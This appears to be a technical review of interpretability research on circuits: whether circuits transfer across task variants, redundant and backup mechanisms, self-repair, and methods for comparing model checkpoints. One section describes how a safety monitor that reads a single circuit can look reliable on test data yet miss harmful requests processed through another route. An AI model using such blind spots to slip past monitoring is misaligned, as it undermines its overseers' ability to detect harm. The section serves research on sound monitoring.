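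### Why one strategy can help another and then replace it

The shared second layer explains why networks in the same study learned slowly from data that only in-context learning could solve, and faster from data that the hybrid could solve too. When the team gave a network the second layer from one that had finished training with the hybrid strategy, in-context learning emerged quickly even on data that only in-context learning could solve. But a network in which the hybrid had fully formed did not then develop in-context learning. The team called this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

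They captured it in a small mathematical model, which minimises

L = (L_context + μ) · L_hybrid + α · ‖a‖² · ‖d‖²

L_context and L_hybrid are the errors of the two strategies. The vectors a and d represent the first-layer component that each strategy needs, and both errors also depend on shared vectors that represent the second layer. The α term penalises a network for having both a and d, to model competition over the first layer. The vector d is longer than a, so the hybrid takes more time to learn.

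If μ is zero, the first term becomes zero as soon as either error does, and in-context learning, the faster strategy, stays. If μ is positive, the first term becomes zero only when the hybrid's error does. In-context learning then appears first, and the hybrid gradually replaces it.

Based on the model, in-context learning would probably last if it could do the task as well as the hybrid. It probably did worse partly because the example and the query were different drawings of the same character, which made them harder to match. When the researchers used the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer trained this way.

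### The length of the prompt

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence of a change within one checkpoint, because they varied how much of a sequence the network sees. Their sequences come from *Markov chains*, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences drawn from between 4 and 2,048 different chains, each with ten states.

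A network can memorise the training chains and work out which of them fit the prompt, which the team calls retrieval. It can also estimate the probabilities from the prompt alone, which they call inference. Either approach can use how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another, which gives four algorithms:

| | Uses how often states occur | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
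| Retrieval | Weights the memorised chains by how well their usual state frequencies fit the prompt, then averages their predictions | Weights the memorised chains by how well their transitions fit the prompt, then averages their predictions |
| Inference | Predicts each state in proportion to its frequency in the prompt | Predicts each state by how often it has followed the current state in the prompt |

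The last of these estimates the probability that state j follows state i as

P(j after i) = (1 + nᵢⱼ) / (10 + nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times i has already been followed by a state, and nᵢⱼ is the number of times that state was j. If i has occurred 20 times and j followed it 9 times, the estimate is 10/30.

Park's team used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first was to shuffle the prompt, which disrupts only the algorithms that use transitions. The second was to check whether the network's predictions on an unfamiliar chain were closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random chains, as they would be if it were using retrieval. The team also found that a weighted mixture of the four algorithms fit the network's predictions almost perfectly.

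Networks trained on few chains mostly used retrieval, and those trained on many used inference. With an intermediate number, a network started with retrieval, switched to inference, and then slowly returned to retrieval. Its error on familiar chains changed smoothly throughout, so the reversal could not have been detected from that error alone. Performance on unfamiliar chains worsened as retrieval returned. The mixture weights predicted this decline, although the team had fitted them only on familiar chains.

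The network's size and the complexity of the data also affected which algorithm dominated. A network with internal vectors four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains before it used inference from transitions, presumably because it could memorise more. With two possible states instead of ten, inference from transitions almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains.

With the weights fixed, changing only the length of the prompt could also change which algorithm best described the predictions. But the best description of the outputs may change without the model using different components. Park and colleagues point out that retrieval and inference are both Bayesian inference with different starting assumptions. A single procedure that balanced memorised chains against fresh estimates could move from one towards the other as the prompt supplied more evidence.

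Their internal evidence, which they call preliminary, is mostly useful for studying changes during training. They could reconstruct the memorised chains from the MLP neurons when the network used retrieval, but not when it used inference from transitions. To show the same kind of change within one checkpoint, an experimenter could ablate those neurons and test whether performance drops by different amounts on short and long prompts.

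### Instructions and examples in language models

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied versions of OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using pairs of tasks with the same query but different instructions. For example, the model has to give an animal's typical colour in one task and say whether the same animal can fly in the other.

To locate the model's summary of an instruction, they saved the residual stream activations at the instruction's last token, which they call *instruction vectors*. They then ran the model on the query with only a filler token in front, and replaced the filler's activations at one or two layers with the saved ones. This improved the rank of the right answer, so the model encodes part of the task information before it reads the query.

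Replacing two layers at once helped more than the sum of the gains from replacing each alone. The team scored rank as one divided by the answer's position, which could exaggerate this effect because a move from tenth place to first counts ten times as much as a move from hundredth to tenth. But they found the same pattern in the logits. A test that replaces one layer at a time may therefore miss activations that matter mainly in combination, which makes it harder to trace how later layers use the instruction.

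Using a different method, which doesn't assume that separate effects add up, Bigoulaeva's team found that later layers use different pathways depending on the instruction vector. They call the vectors *circuit selectors*. The base model forms such vectors too, but the team reports that the vectors select circuits only after instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions). If so, fine-tuning gave a new use to a representation the model already had. Still, some difference in the later computation is unavoidable, because naming a colour and answering yes or no require different facts and outputs.

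Changing the format of a question keeps more of the task fixed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, pointing in almost unrelated directions. They also found other vectors, likewise built from attention-head outputs, that represent the concept more consistently across formats. Some of the difference may reflect the form of the output, since a multiple-choice answer can be a letter where an open-ended one is a word. A new direction could also carry the same information to the same later computation.

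In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks through either examples or a short instruction, so the right answer to each query stayed the same. This comes closer to changing only the mechanism. According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues' summary, the two kinds of prompt produce task representations in different but overlapping sets of attention heads, and using both representations together helps the model. This is good evidence that the task information reaches the rest of the model by partly different routes, but the components that then apply the task to the query could still be the same.

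Changes in wording may have similar effects. Makou and colleagues describe a study by Franco and others (2026) in which three language models had to name the right person in a sentence. Different sentence templates led to systematically different circuits, and a head with the same overall role could carry different internal signals. But the templates also changed the order of the names. Franco's team also did not test whether a circuit found with one template works on another, so the circuits may differ only because of how they were searched for.

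## How many mechanisms for one task does a single model hold?

If a search finds a different circuit for each wording of a task, the model may have several mechanisms, or the search may have found several parts of one. A *transfer test* helps distinguish these cases by checking whether a circuit found on one set of inputs still accounts for the model's behaviour on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found that circuits for versions of the same task often fail to transfer. By contrast, Makou and colleagues (2026) found circuits that look different but work almost equally well on each other's inputs.

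### Circuits that fail to transfer

Rai's team wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant changed one feature, such as the number of names or the order of the words, but kept the same rule for the right answer. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on the tasks it could do. For each variant, they took the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effect on the answer as its circuit, then tested that circuit on the other variants.

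A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin. The team set the margin by repeatedly redrawing the test prompts and recording how much one circuit's score varied. The median margin was 0.056.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding the object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
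| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The largest drop came from the box task in Qwen. Each prompt puts eight objects in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. On questions about the last box, the circuit found on those questions has a faithfulness of 0.93, and the circuit found on first-box questions has 0.27. The shortfall of 0.66 is far beyond the noise margin. In the other direction there is no shortfall: on first-box questions, the last-box circuit scores 1.22 and the first-box circuit only 0.80. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own questions, but its full results give 0.80.)

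The last-box circuit can therefore answer both kinds of question, while the first-box circuit lacks something required for last-box questions. The first-box circuit's score falls from 0.89 on the second box to 0.68 on the seventh, then drops to 0.27 on the eighth. Much of the difference seems specific to the final object, which comes just before the question.

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of the seven are weak evidence, because in each one a transferred circuit still scores above 0.9 and counts as a failure only because the target's own circuit scores higher. The other four are more convincing. In all three models, circuits for prompts about "Mary" and "John" fail on prompts about "Person X" and "Person Y", and vice versa, with scores between 0.56 and 0.79. The fourth pair is the first and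 last box in Llama.

The noise margin accounts for the choice of test prompts but not of the prompts used to find the circuit. When the team searched for the circuit separately on each half of one variant's prompts, the two resulting circuits shared only 58% of their combined edges. So some of the narrower failures might disappear with a second search.

### How a faithful circuit can hide a mixture

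A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still combine more than one mechanism. Researchers can miss this because they usually search for one circuit per task and take high faithfulness as a sign that they have found its mechanism. Rai's team demonstrated the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks. In Llama, a circuit found on addition scores 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while a circuit found on the box task scores 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scores 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A researcher who saw only those last two scores couldn't tell that the circuit combines two computations that can't replace each other.

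This happens because the search averages each edge's estimated effect over all the examples and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Suppose half the examples depend on edge A and half on edge B, each with an effect of 0.8, while most other edges have an average effect of 0.1. Edges A and B both average 0.4, so the search keeps both, and the circuit contains the edge that each test example depends on. The circuits are also large enough to hold two mechanisms, since 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000. In the mixed circuit, 15% of the edges came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, 28% from both and 2% from neither.

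Mixing doesn't always happen. With a cruder estimate of the effects, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

To address this, the team groups the examples before averaging. For each example, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total estimated effect. They compress each list to 20 numbers, cluster examples with similar numbers, and run the ordinary circuit search on each cluster. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. On the seven pairs that fail both ways, between 87% and 100% of examples were in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For four of the seven, the search then found circuits that each worked on a different variant. For the remaining 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. A cluster is therefore a hypothesis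 about a mechanism, and its circuit still needs a transfer test.

Grouping examples also can't separate mechanisms that work together on the same example. Rai and colleagues cite *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), in which Nikankin and others found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. For 37 + 25, for example, one rule might favour answers between 55 and 70, and another might favour answers ending in 2. Neither rule computes the sum, but 62 is the only answer both favour. Such a model could be described as having one mechanism for addition if we count the whole bag, or dozens if we count each rule. Rai's addition results are compatible with the model using the same bag for every phrasing, because none of the five addition pairs failed in both directions.

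### Circuits that differ and still transfer

Makou's team kept the task and the prompt layout fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, so the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that followed the words' natural frequencies. The team found one circuit for each combination of five Pythia models, these five conditions and three independent sets of prompts, for a total of 75.

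The circuits seemed specialised when compared by their edges, but repeated searches within one band found circuits that differed nearly as much as those from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, and only about 15% of the edges found appeared under all five conditions. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, and rare words had larger circuits in the four biggest.

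The circuits nevertheless transferred between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others, and the gap was just as small in the other models. The edges found under at least three of the five conditions matched the full circuits almost exactly in every model except the smallest.

The team also tried to isolate the edges that differ. They started from the edges common to all conditions, added those they classed as specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% transferred. These percentages may overstate how well band-specific edges transfer, because the added set may have included edges shared by most conditions. The gains are as large as the whole gap between the common edges and the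 complete circuit, and the paper attributes nearly all of that gap to those shared edges. If they were included, much of the transfer would follow automatically. This problem doesn't affect the accuracies of the complete circuits.

In a separate test, the team took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. The team made the swaps at whichever layer worked best, which was late in all four models, from layer 13 of 16 in one to layer 23 of 24 in another. By then the model may already have found the target word. The test shows that the bands share a format for the result, but it gives weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

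One real difference between bands was that the models settled on their final prediction later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. Makou's team could not explain the delay. It could come from a single mechanism that needs more layers to reach a clear answer on rare words.

A negative result from these tests is more convincing because they gave a positive one in the cue-controlled transformers with two known rules, where edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method might still miss finer differences, because it keeps or removes an edge at all prompt positions at once and does not test parts within a component.

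### What counts as evidence of a second mechanism

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Makou's team changed a property that doesn't matter for copying a sequence, whereas many of Rai's variants changed something that could matter to the computation, such as the answer's position in the prompt. On the task of Rai's that is closest to Makou's, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways.

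Together they support the rule that a difference in structure is not enough to show a different mechanism. In Rai's figures, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so overlap did not distinguish these two outcomes. It was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that transferred neither way, but that is not far below the 0.58 for two halves of a single variant. A researcher who finds different circuits should first check how much the circuits found by repeated searches on the same inputs differ, and then test transfer in both directions.

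Even then, one-way transfer is ambiguous. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Rai's circuits all have the same number of edges, so size can't explain their 86 one-way pairs. But a fixed number of edges may include all the important ones for one variant and miss some for another, even if both variants use the same mechanism.

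The test also has to keep only the edges in the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. These extra connections raised the accuracy of Makou's common edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough that almost any circuit would appear to transfer.

A successful transfer shows that a circuit is sufficient for the new inputs, but the model may rely on a different mechanism when it processes them.

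### Nearly separate circuits for the same prompts

That limit matters because one set of prompts can have many sufficient circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that names the right person, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. On other standard tasks, mostly tests of grammar, the two circuits found for each task shared 5% to 11% of their combined edges.

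Chen's team conclude that the model holds several distinct mechanisms, all active in normal operation, but some of their results suggest that the mechanisms are less distinct than that. When they disabled the first circuit, the model chose the right name 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yet this removed only 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, the ones it shares with the first. Either those shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, the second circuit does not keep the model working when the first one fails.

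The shared edges seem to matter. Twenty circuits averaging about 930 edges had only 11 edges in common, but an 11-edge core found by intersecting circuits in this way was right more than 90% of the time by itself. The team reduced this core to three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. These three alone reached 86.7% accuracy, and removing them from the larger circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%.

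The team then split the prompts by the order of the names and, for each order, found accurate circuits that avoided all three edges. These circuits may solve an easier problem, because if the correct name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting which name the sentence repeats.

Testing components one at a time can also be misleading. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so each would seem unimportant if tested alone, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

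Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such pairs exist. It treats each edge e as adding a contribution Jₑ(x) to the logits on input x, and assumes that two sets of edges, A and B, have little overlap but nearly equal totals on every input:

|Σ Jₑ(x) over A − Σ Jₑ(x) over B| ≤ δ

It also assumes that each circuit's logits stay within δ of the full model's, and that the full model's preferred answer always leads by at least γ, where δ is less than γ/2. In the worst case, the leading answer loses δ and its closest rival gains δ, so the lead is at least γ − 2δ, which is positive. Both circuits therefore give the full model's answers. For example, if the lead is 4 and δ is 1.5, a lead of at least 1 remains.

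This theorem assumes the redundancy rather than proving it. The paper argues that redundancy is likely by counting circuits. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of edges that, on a small enough set of prompts, two of them must produce nearly the same logits. But this guarantees only that the two circuits agree with each other, possibly on wrong answers. The paper still has to assume that they are close to the full model, so the experiments are better evidence of redundancy than the proof.

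### Alternative groups of neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied a similar question for groups of neurons within a circuit, using two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model was asked only for the country. In 28 of 32 cases, across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the model then preferred "France" to "Paris", or the equivalent. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

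Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original lead for the right answer was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

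This pattern can be explained without several mechanisms, because more subsets can overturn a small lead than a large one. Part of the effect was also disruption, since activations from an unrelated question typically removed 85% to 92% of the lead. The experiment shows that there are several ways to change the model's answer, but not that the model has several ways to produce it.

### Backup behaviour

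Backup mechanisms can also stay hidden until part of the model is disabled. In the GPT-2 circuit for naming the right person, certain attention heads copy the name into the answer. When researchers disabled them, other heads that had contributed little took over some of the copying. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a whole attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another attention layer increased its contribution. They also found that late MLP layers play a balancing role, normally reducing the score of the leading answer. The effect appeared even in models trained without *dropout*, a method that disables random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to make it learn backups.

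In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of a special task. The rest of the model often compensated for part of the lost head's effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and on some it more than made up for the loss.

Part of the compensation comes from normalization rather than a backup component. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes its logits. If ablating a head shrinks the stream from 10 to 8, the rescaling multiplies what remains by an extra 1.25, so the other contributions to the right answer grow. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally suppress an answer and do so less when the answer is weaker.

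*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) extends this second explanation, arguing that much apparent self-repair comes from components that already counteract others in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 5 to the right answer's logit, and a second head subtracts 2 in response. Ablating the first head also removes the second head's subtraction, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. No reserve mechanism has started up, but the 2-point difference looks like repair.

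Counterweights may not explain all of the compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separated the components known to suppress copied answers from the rest of GPT-2 XL. With ten heads ablated, compensation totaled 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from changes in the other heads and MLP layers. With twenty or more ablated, those changes contributed at least twice as much as the known suppressors. The paper calls this share the backup response, but it is a net total over many components and could include unidentified counterweights.

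Real backups are hard to find in an undamaged model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. This ranking identified the eight backup heads documented in earlier research with an AUROC of 0.60, little better than guessing. Ablating the three main name-copying heads first, then ranking the others by how much their effects had grown, raised the AUROC to 0.94.

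Compensation can occur without a researcher disabling anything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found it in Pythia-410M after storing the weights of some important heads at only 4 bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. This was deliberately done badly to cause damage, so how much compensation occurs in normal use is unknown. The result still suggests that compressing a model could shift work between components while the answers stay much the same.

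### What redundancy means for a monitor

None of these experiments included a monitor, but they suggest how one that reads a single circuit could fail. Suppose a monitor reads circuit A and catches 98% of the harmful requests that the model processes through A, but only 10% of those it processes through circuit B. If 95% of the harmful requests in the test set use A, the monitor catches 93.6% overall and looks reliable. If half of the harmful requests in actual use go through B, it catches only 54%. Its designer would have to test each variant of the request separately to discover this in advance, because an average over the test set can hide the second mechanism, as Rai's mixed circuits did.

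A monitor could instead read the residual stream at a point after both routes have written to it. This works only if the routes write the information in a similar form, as they apparently did for Makou's common and rare words. Reading at a later point also reveals less about how the model reached its answer.

The size of the components a monitor reads also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of single neurons. About 80% to 90% of a typical example's head-and-layer circuit recurred across other examples of the task. But under one of the two search methods, disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own, so activity in these components is weak evidence of which task the model is doing. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of a typical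 example's circuit recurred in most other examples. A monitor that reads a fixed set of neurons would therefore miss most of the neurons involved in any given example.

A component that passes an ablation test may still be useless for monitoring. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from a question about another city changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. A monitor therefore could not have used them to identify the city in the question.

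An operator can still test a monitor by ablating the circuit it reads. If the model keeps performing the monitored behaviour, that behaviour has another route, at least in the damaged model. If the behaviour stops, the model may still have another circuit that can produce it. Chen's first circuit was necessary by this test, but a second search found another circuit that could do the task alone.

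## How can two versions of a model be compared for a change of mechanism?

A developer with an old and a new checkpoint can search each one for circuits and test whether those circuits work in the other. This is slow, covers one task at a time, and requires some idea of which task to examine. Faster comparisons need only the models' outputs or one pass over their activations, but they detect fewer kinds of change, and some also pick up differences unrelated to the mechanism.

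### Changing the inputs

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) compare models by changing one attribute of the input at a time. They treat each image as the product of independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention gives one attribute a random value and leaves the others alone. A model is *invariant* to the intervention if its average loss stays the same:

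average loss with attribute i randomised = loss on the original inputs

Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

Suppose every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One model recognises the animal's shape, the other recognises the background, and both are right 98% of the time. On photos with random backgrounds, the shape model still scores 98% but the background model drops to about 50%. If we randomise the animal and keep the background, the background model still gives the original answer but the shape model often does not. The models are invariant to different changes in the input, so they are mechanistically dissimilar.

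Lubana's team tested this on small photos of ten kinds of object. In some training sets, they added a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position revealed the right answer. Randomizing the box's position made networks trained with it do much worse, but didn't affect the performance of networks trained without it.

They also compared the models' weights by mixing them in different proportions, (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for t between 0 and 1. If the loss rises somewhere along this line, even after the experimenter reorders one model's neurons to match the other's, the models are mechanistically dissimilar. If the loss doesn't rise, the mechanism may still have changed. The loss usually doesn't rise between a model and its ordinary fine-tuned version, and they found that such fine-tuning can leave a network relying on the box.

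The input test takes little work and is useful because it predicts which unfamiliar inputs a model will get wrong. But it covers only the attributes the tester thinks to change and, like any test of outputs, it can't distinguish a complete lookup table from a rule.

### Comparing activations

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way. The experimenter records one layer of each model in a table, X for the old and Y for the new, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average,

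CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and XᵀY measures how strongly each old neuron varies with each new one. The result lies between 0 and 1. According to *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), it stays the same if we rotate the activations or multiply them all by the same number, but not if we stretch some directions more than others.

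CKA can be close to 1 even when a computation has moved to a different layer. For example, let a and b each be +1 or −1, which gives four inputs, and let the task be to output their product ab. At some layer, the old checkpoint has two neurons with values 10a and b, and it multiplies the signals in a later layer. The new checkpoint's neurons have values 10a and ab, so it has already computed the answer. Over the four inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY both have 400 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while XᵀY has a single non-zero entry, 400. CKA is therefore 160,000 / 160,016, or 0.9999. It is this high because the large neuron shared by both checkpoints dominates the score. If that neuron had the value a instead of 10a in both checkpoints, CKA would be 0.5.

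Suppose the old neurons are a and b, and the new ones are 10a and b. If the next layer divides its weight on the first neuron by ten, nothing else in the network changes, but CKA is only 0.71. With more features, CKA can drop much further without any change in the network's function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that there are pairs of representations of the same function for which linear CKA tends to zero. Irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that strong noise in one of two otherwise identical representations limits CKA to roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the signal occupies and P is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.1. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues,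 2023) found that one can often manipulate CKA easily without substantially changing what the models do.

CKA scores also need to be compared with a chance level, because the usual estimate is too high when the number of inputs is limited, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. An experimenter can estimate the chance level by shuffling the rows of one table, so that each old activation is paired with a new activation for a different input. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), this level rises with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses. Truong found that this number can fall late in training in networks that had grokked, so the ordinary CKA score may change for this reason alone. Debiased CKA, which has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, is a reasonable way to choose which layers to examine, but neither a high nor a low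 score settles whether the mechanism changed.

### Congruity

A distance between two models is easier to interpret next to the distance between two versions of one model that work in the same way. Sun and Toneva built Congruity on this comparison:

1. In each model, find components that don't affect the task.
2. Make variants of each model by altering or disabling some of these components. The variants should still do the task in the original way.
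3. Take two variants of model 1 and one variant of model 2. Measure how far apart their activations are, using the error that remains after fitting the best linear map in each direction.
4. Add 1 to a running total s if the first variant of model 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of model 2. Do the same starting from model 2.
5. Repeat this n times and compute the score, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

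If the models share a mechanism, a variant should be closer to its sibling in about half of the comparisons, so s is near n and the score is near 1. If the sibling is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. With n = 10 and the sibling closer in 13 of the 20 comparisons, the score is 0.7. Harmless stretching doesn't lower the score, because a linear map can undo it. But no linear map turns a and b into ab, so the measure can detect the change that CKA missed.

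Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. The models decided whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task as transformers. Four sort the list and then check it, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm they produced 100 models with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, and it averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Since accuracy was nearly the same throughout and architectures varied within each group, this is good evidence that the score depends on the algorithm.

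Sun and Toneva then studied the task of naming the right person in a sentence. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared their activations on 200 sentences. The average score was 0.13 between models from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within each family. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

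The language-model result is weaker evidence than the first test because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations differ even if their algorithms were the same. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. In GPT-2, comparing next-word prediction on ordinary text with part-of-speech identification gave a score of 0.48, slightly higher than the score for two different ways of sorting. None of these experiments compared two checkpoints from one training run.

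Step 2 can also go wrong when a model has backup components. Sun and Toneva require only that each component be unimportant individually, but such components may matter together, as Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. A variant with several of them disabled might do the task differently or not at all, so it is worth checking each variant's accuracy before using it.

### Crosscoders

None of these methods identifies what has changed inside the model. *Model diffing* tries to list the changes, as a programmer's "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Most model diffing builds on the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature, such as one that is active on requests for harmful instructions.

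In 2024 Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced the *crosscoder* in a note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. From both models' activations on the same token it computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature j, then rebuilds each activation with its own set of directions:

old activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(old)

new activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(new)

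The lengths of the two directions indicate whether one or both models have a feature. If dⱼ(new) accounts for about half of their combined length, both models have it. A fraction near 1 suggests that only the new model has it, and a fraction near 0 suggests that only the old one does.

Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, most with no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared features had almost unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, which one might expect after a change of mechanism, but did not investigate further.

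Many features look exclusive to one model only because of how the crosscoder was trained. To keep few features active, the original version adds a penalty of fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(old)‖ + ‖dⱼ(new)‖) for each feature. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two errors that this penalty causes. In *complete shrinkage*, a feature contributes only a little to the old model, so training reduces the penalty by shrinking the feature's old direction to zero. In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate features. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2fⱼ, the same total as two exclusive features with one such direction each, so nothing discourages the split.

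Minder's team check for both errors by fitting a supposedly new feature to the old model's activations. They divide the best-fitting multiple of the feature by the corresponding multiple for the new model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed a version of this check. The team recommend a different training rule, *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise length. Under this rule, most of the features that seemed exclusive passed.

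To test whether these features matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions near the start of the response still were from the chat model's own. The half of the selected features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap there but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the features did. A crosscoder's list of differences can therefore be accurate and still leave out a large part of the change.

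### Changes that crosscoders miss

A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and a shared feature helps it reconstruct the activations of both models instead of one. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue that a feature exclusive to one model is therefore worth including only if it is active often, which may explain why exclusive features tend to combine unrelated contexts. In their models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. When they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared material and gave those a lighter penalty, the exclusive features became easier to interpret.

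Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and divide the whole dictionary in advance into old-only, new-only and shared features. On artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than earlier designs did, but it generally produced more false positives.

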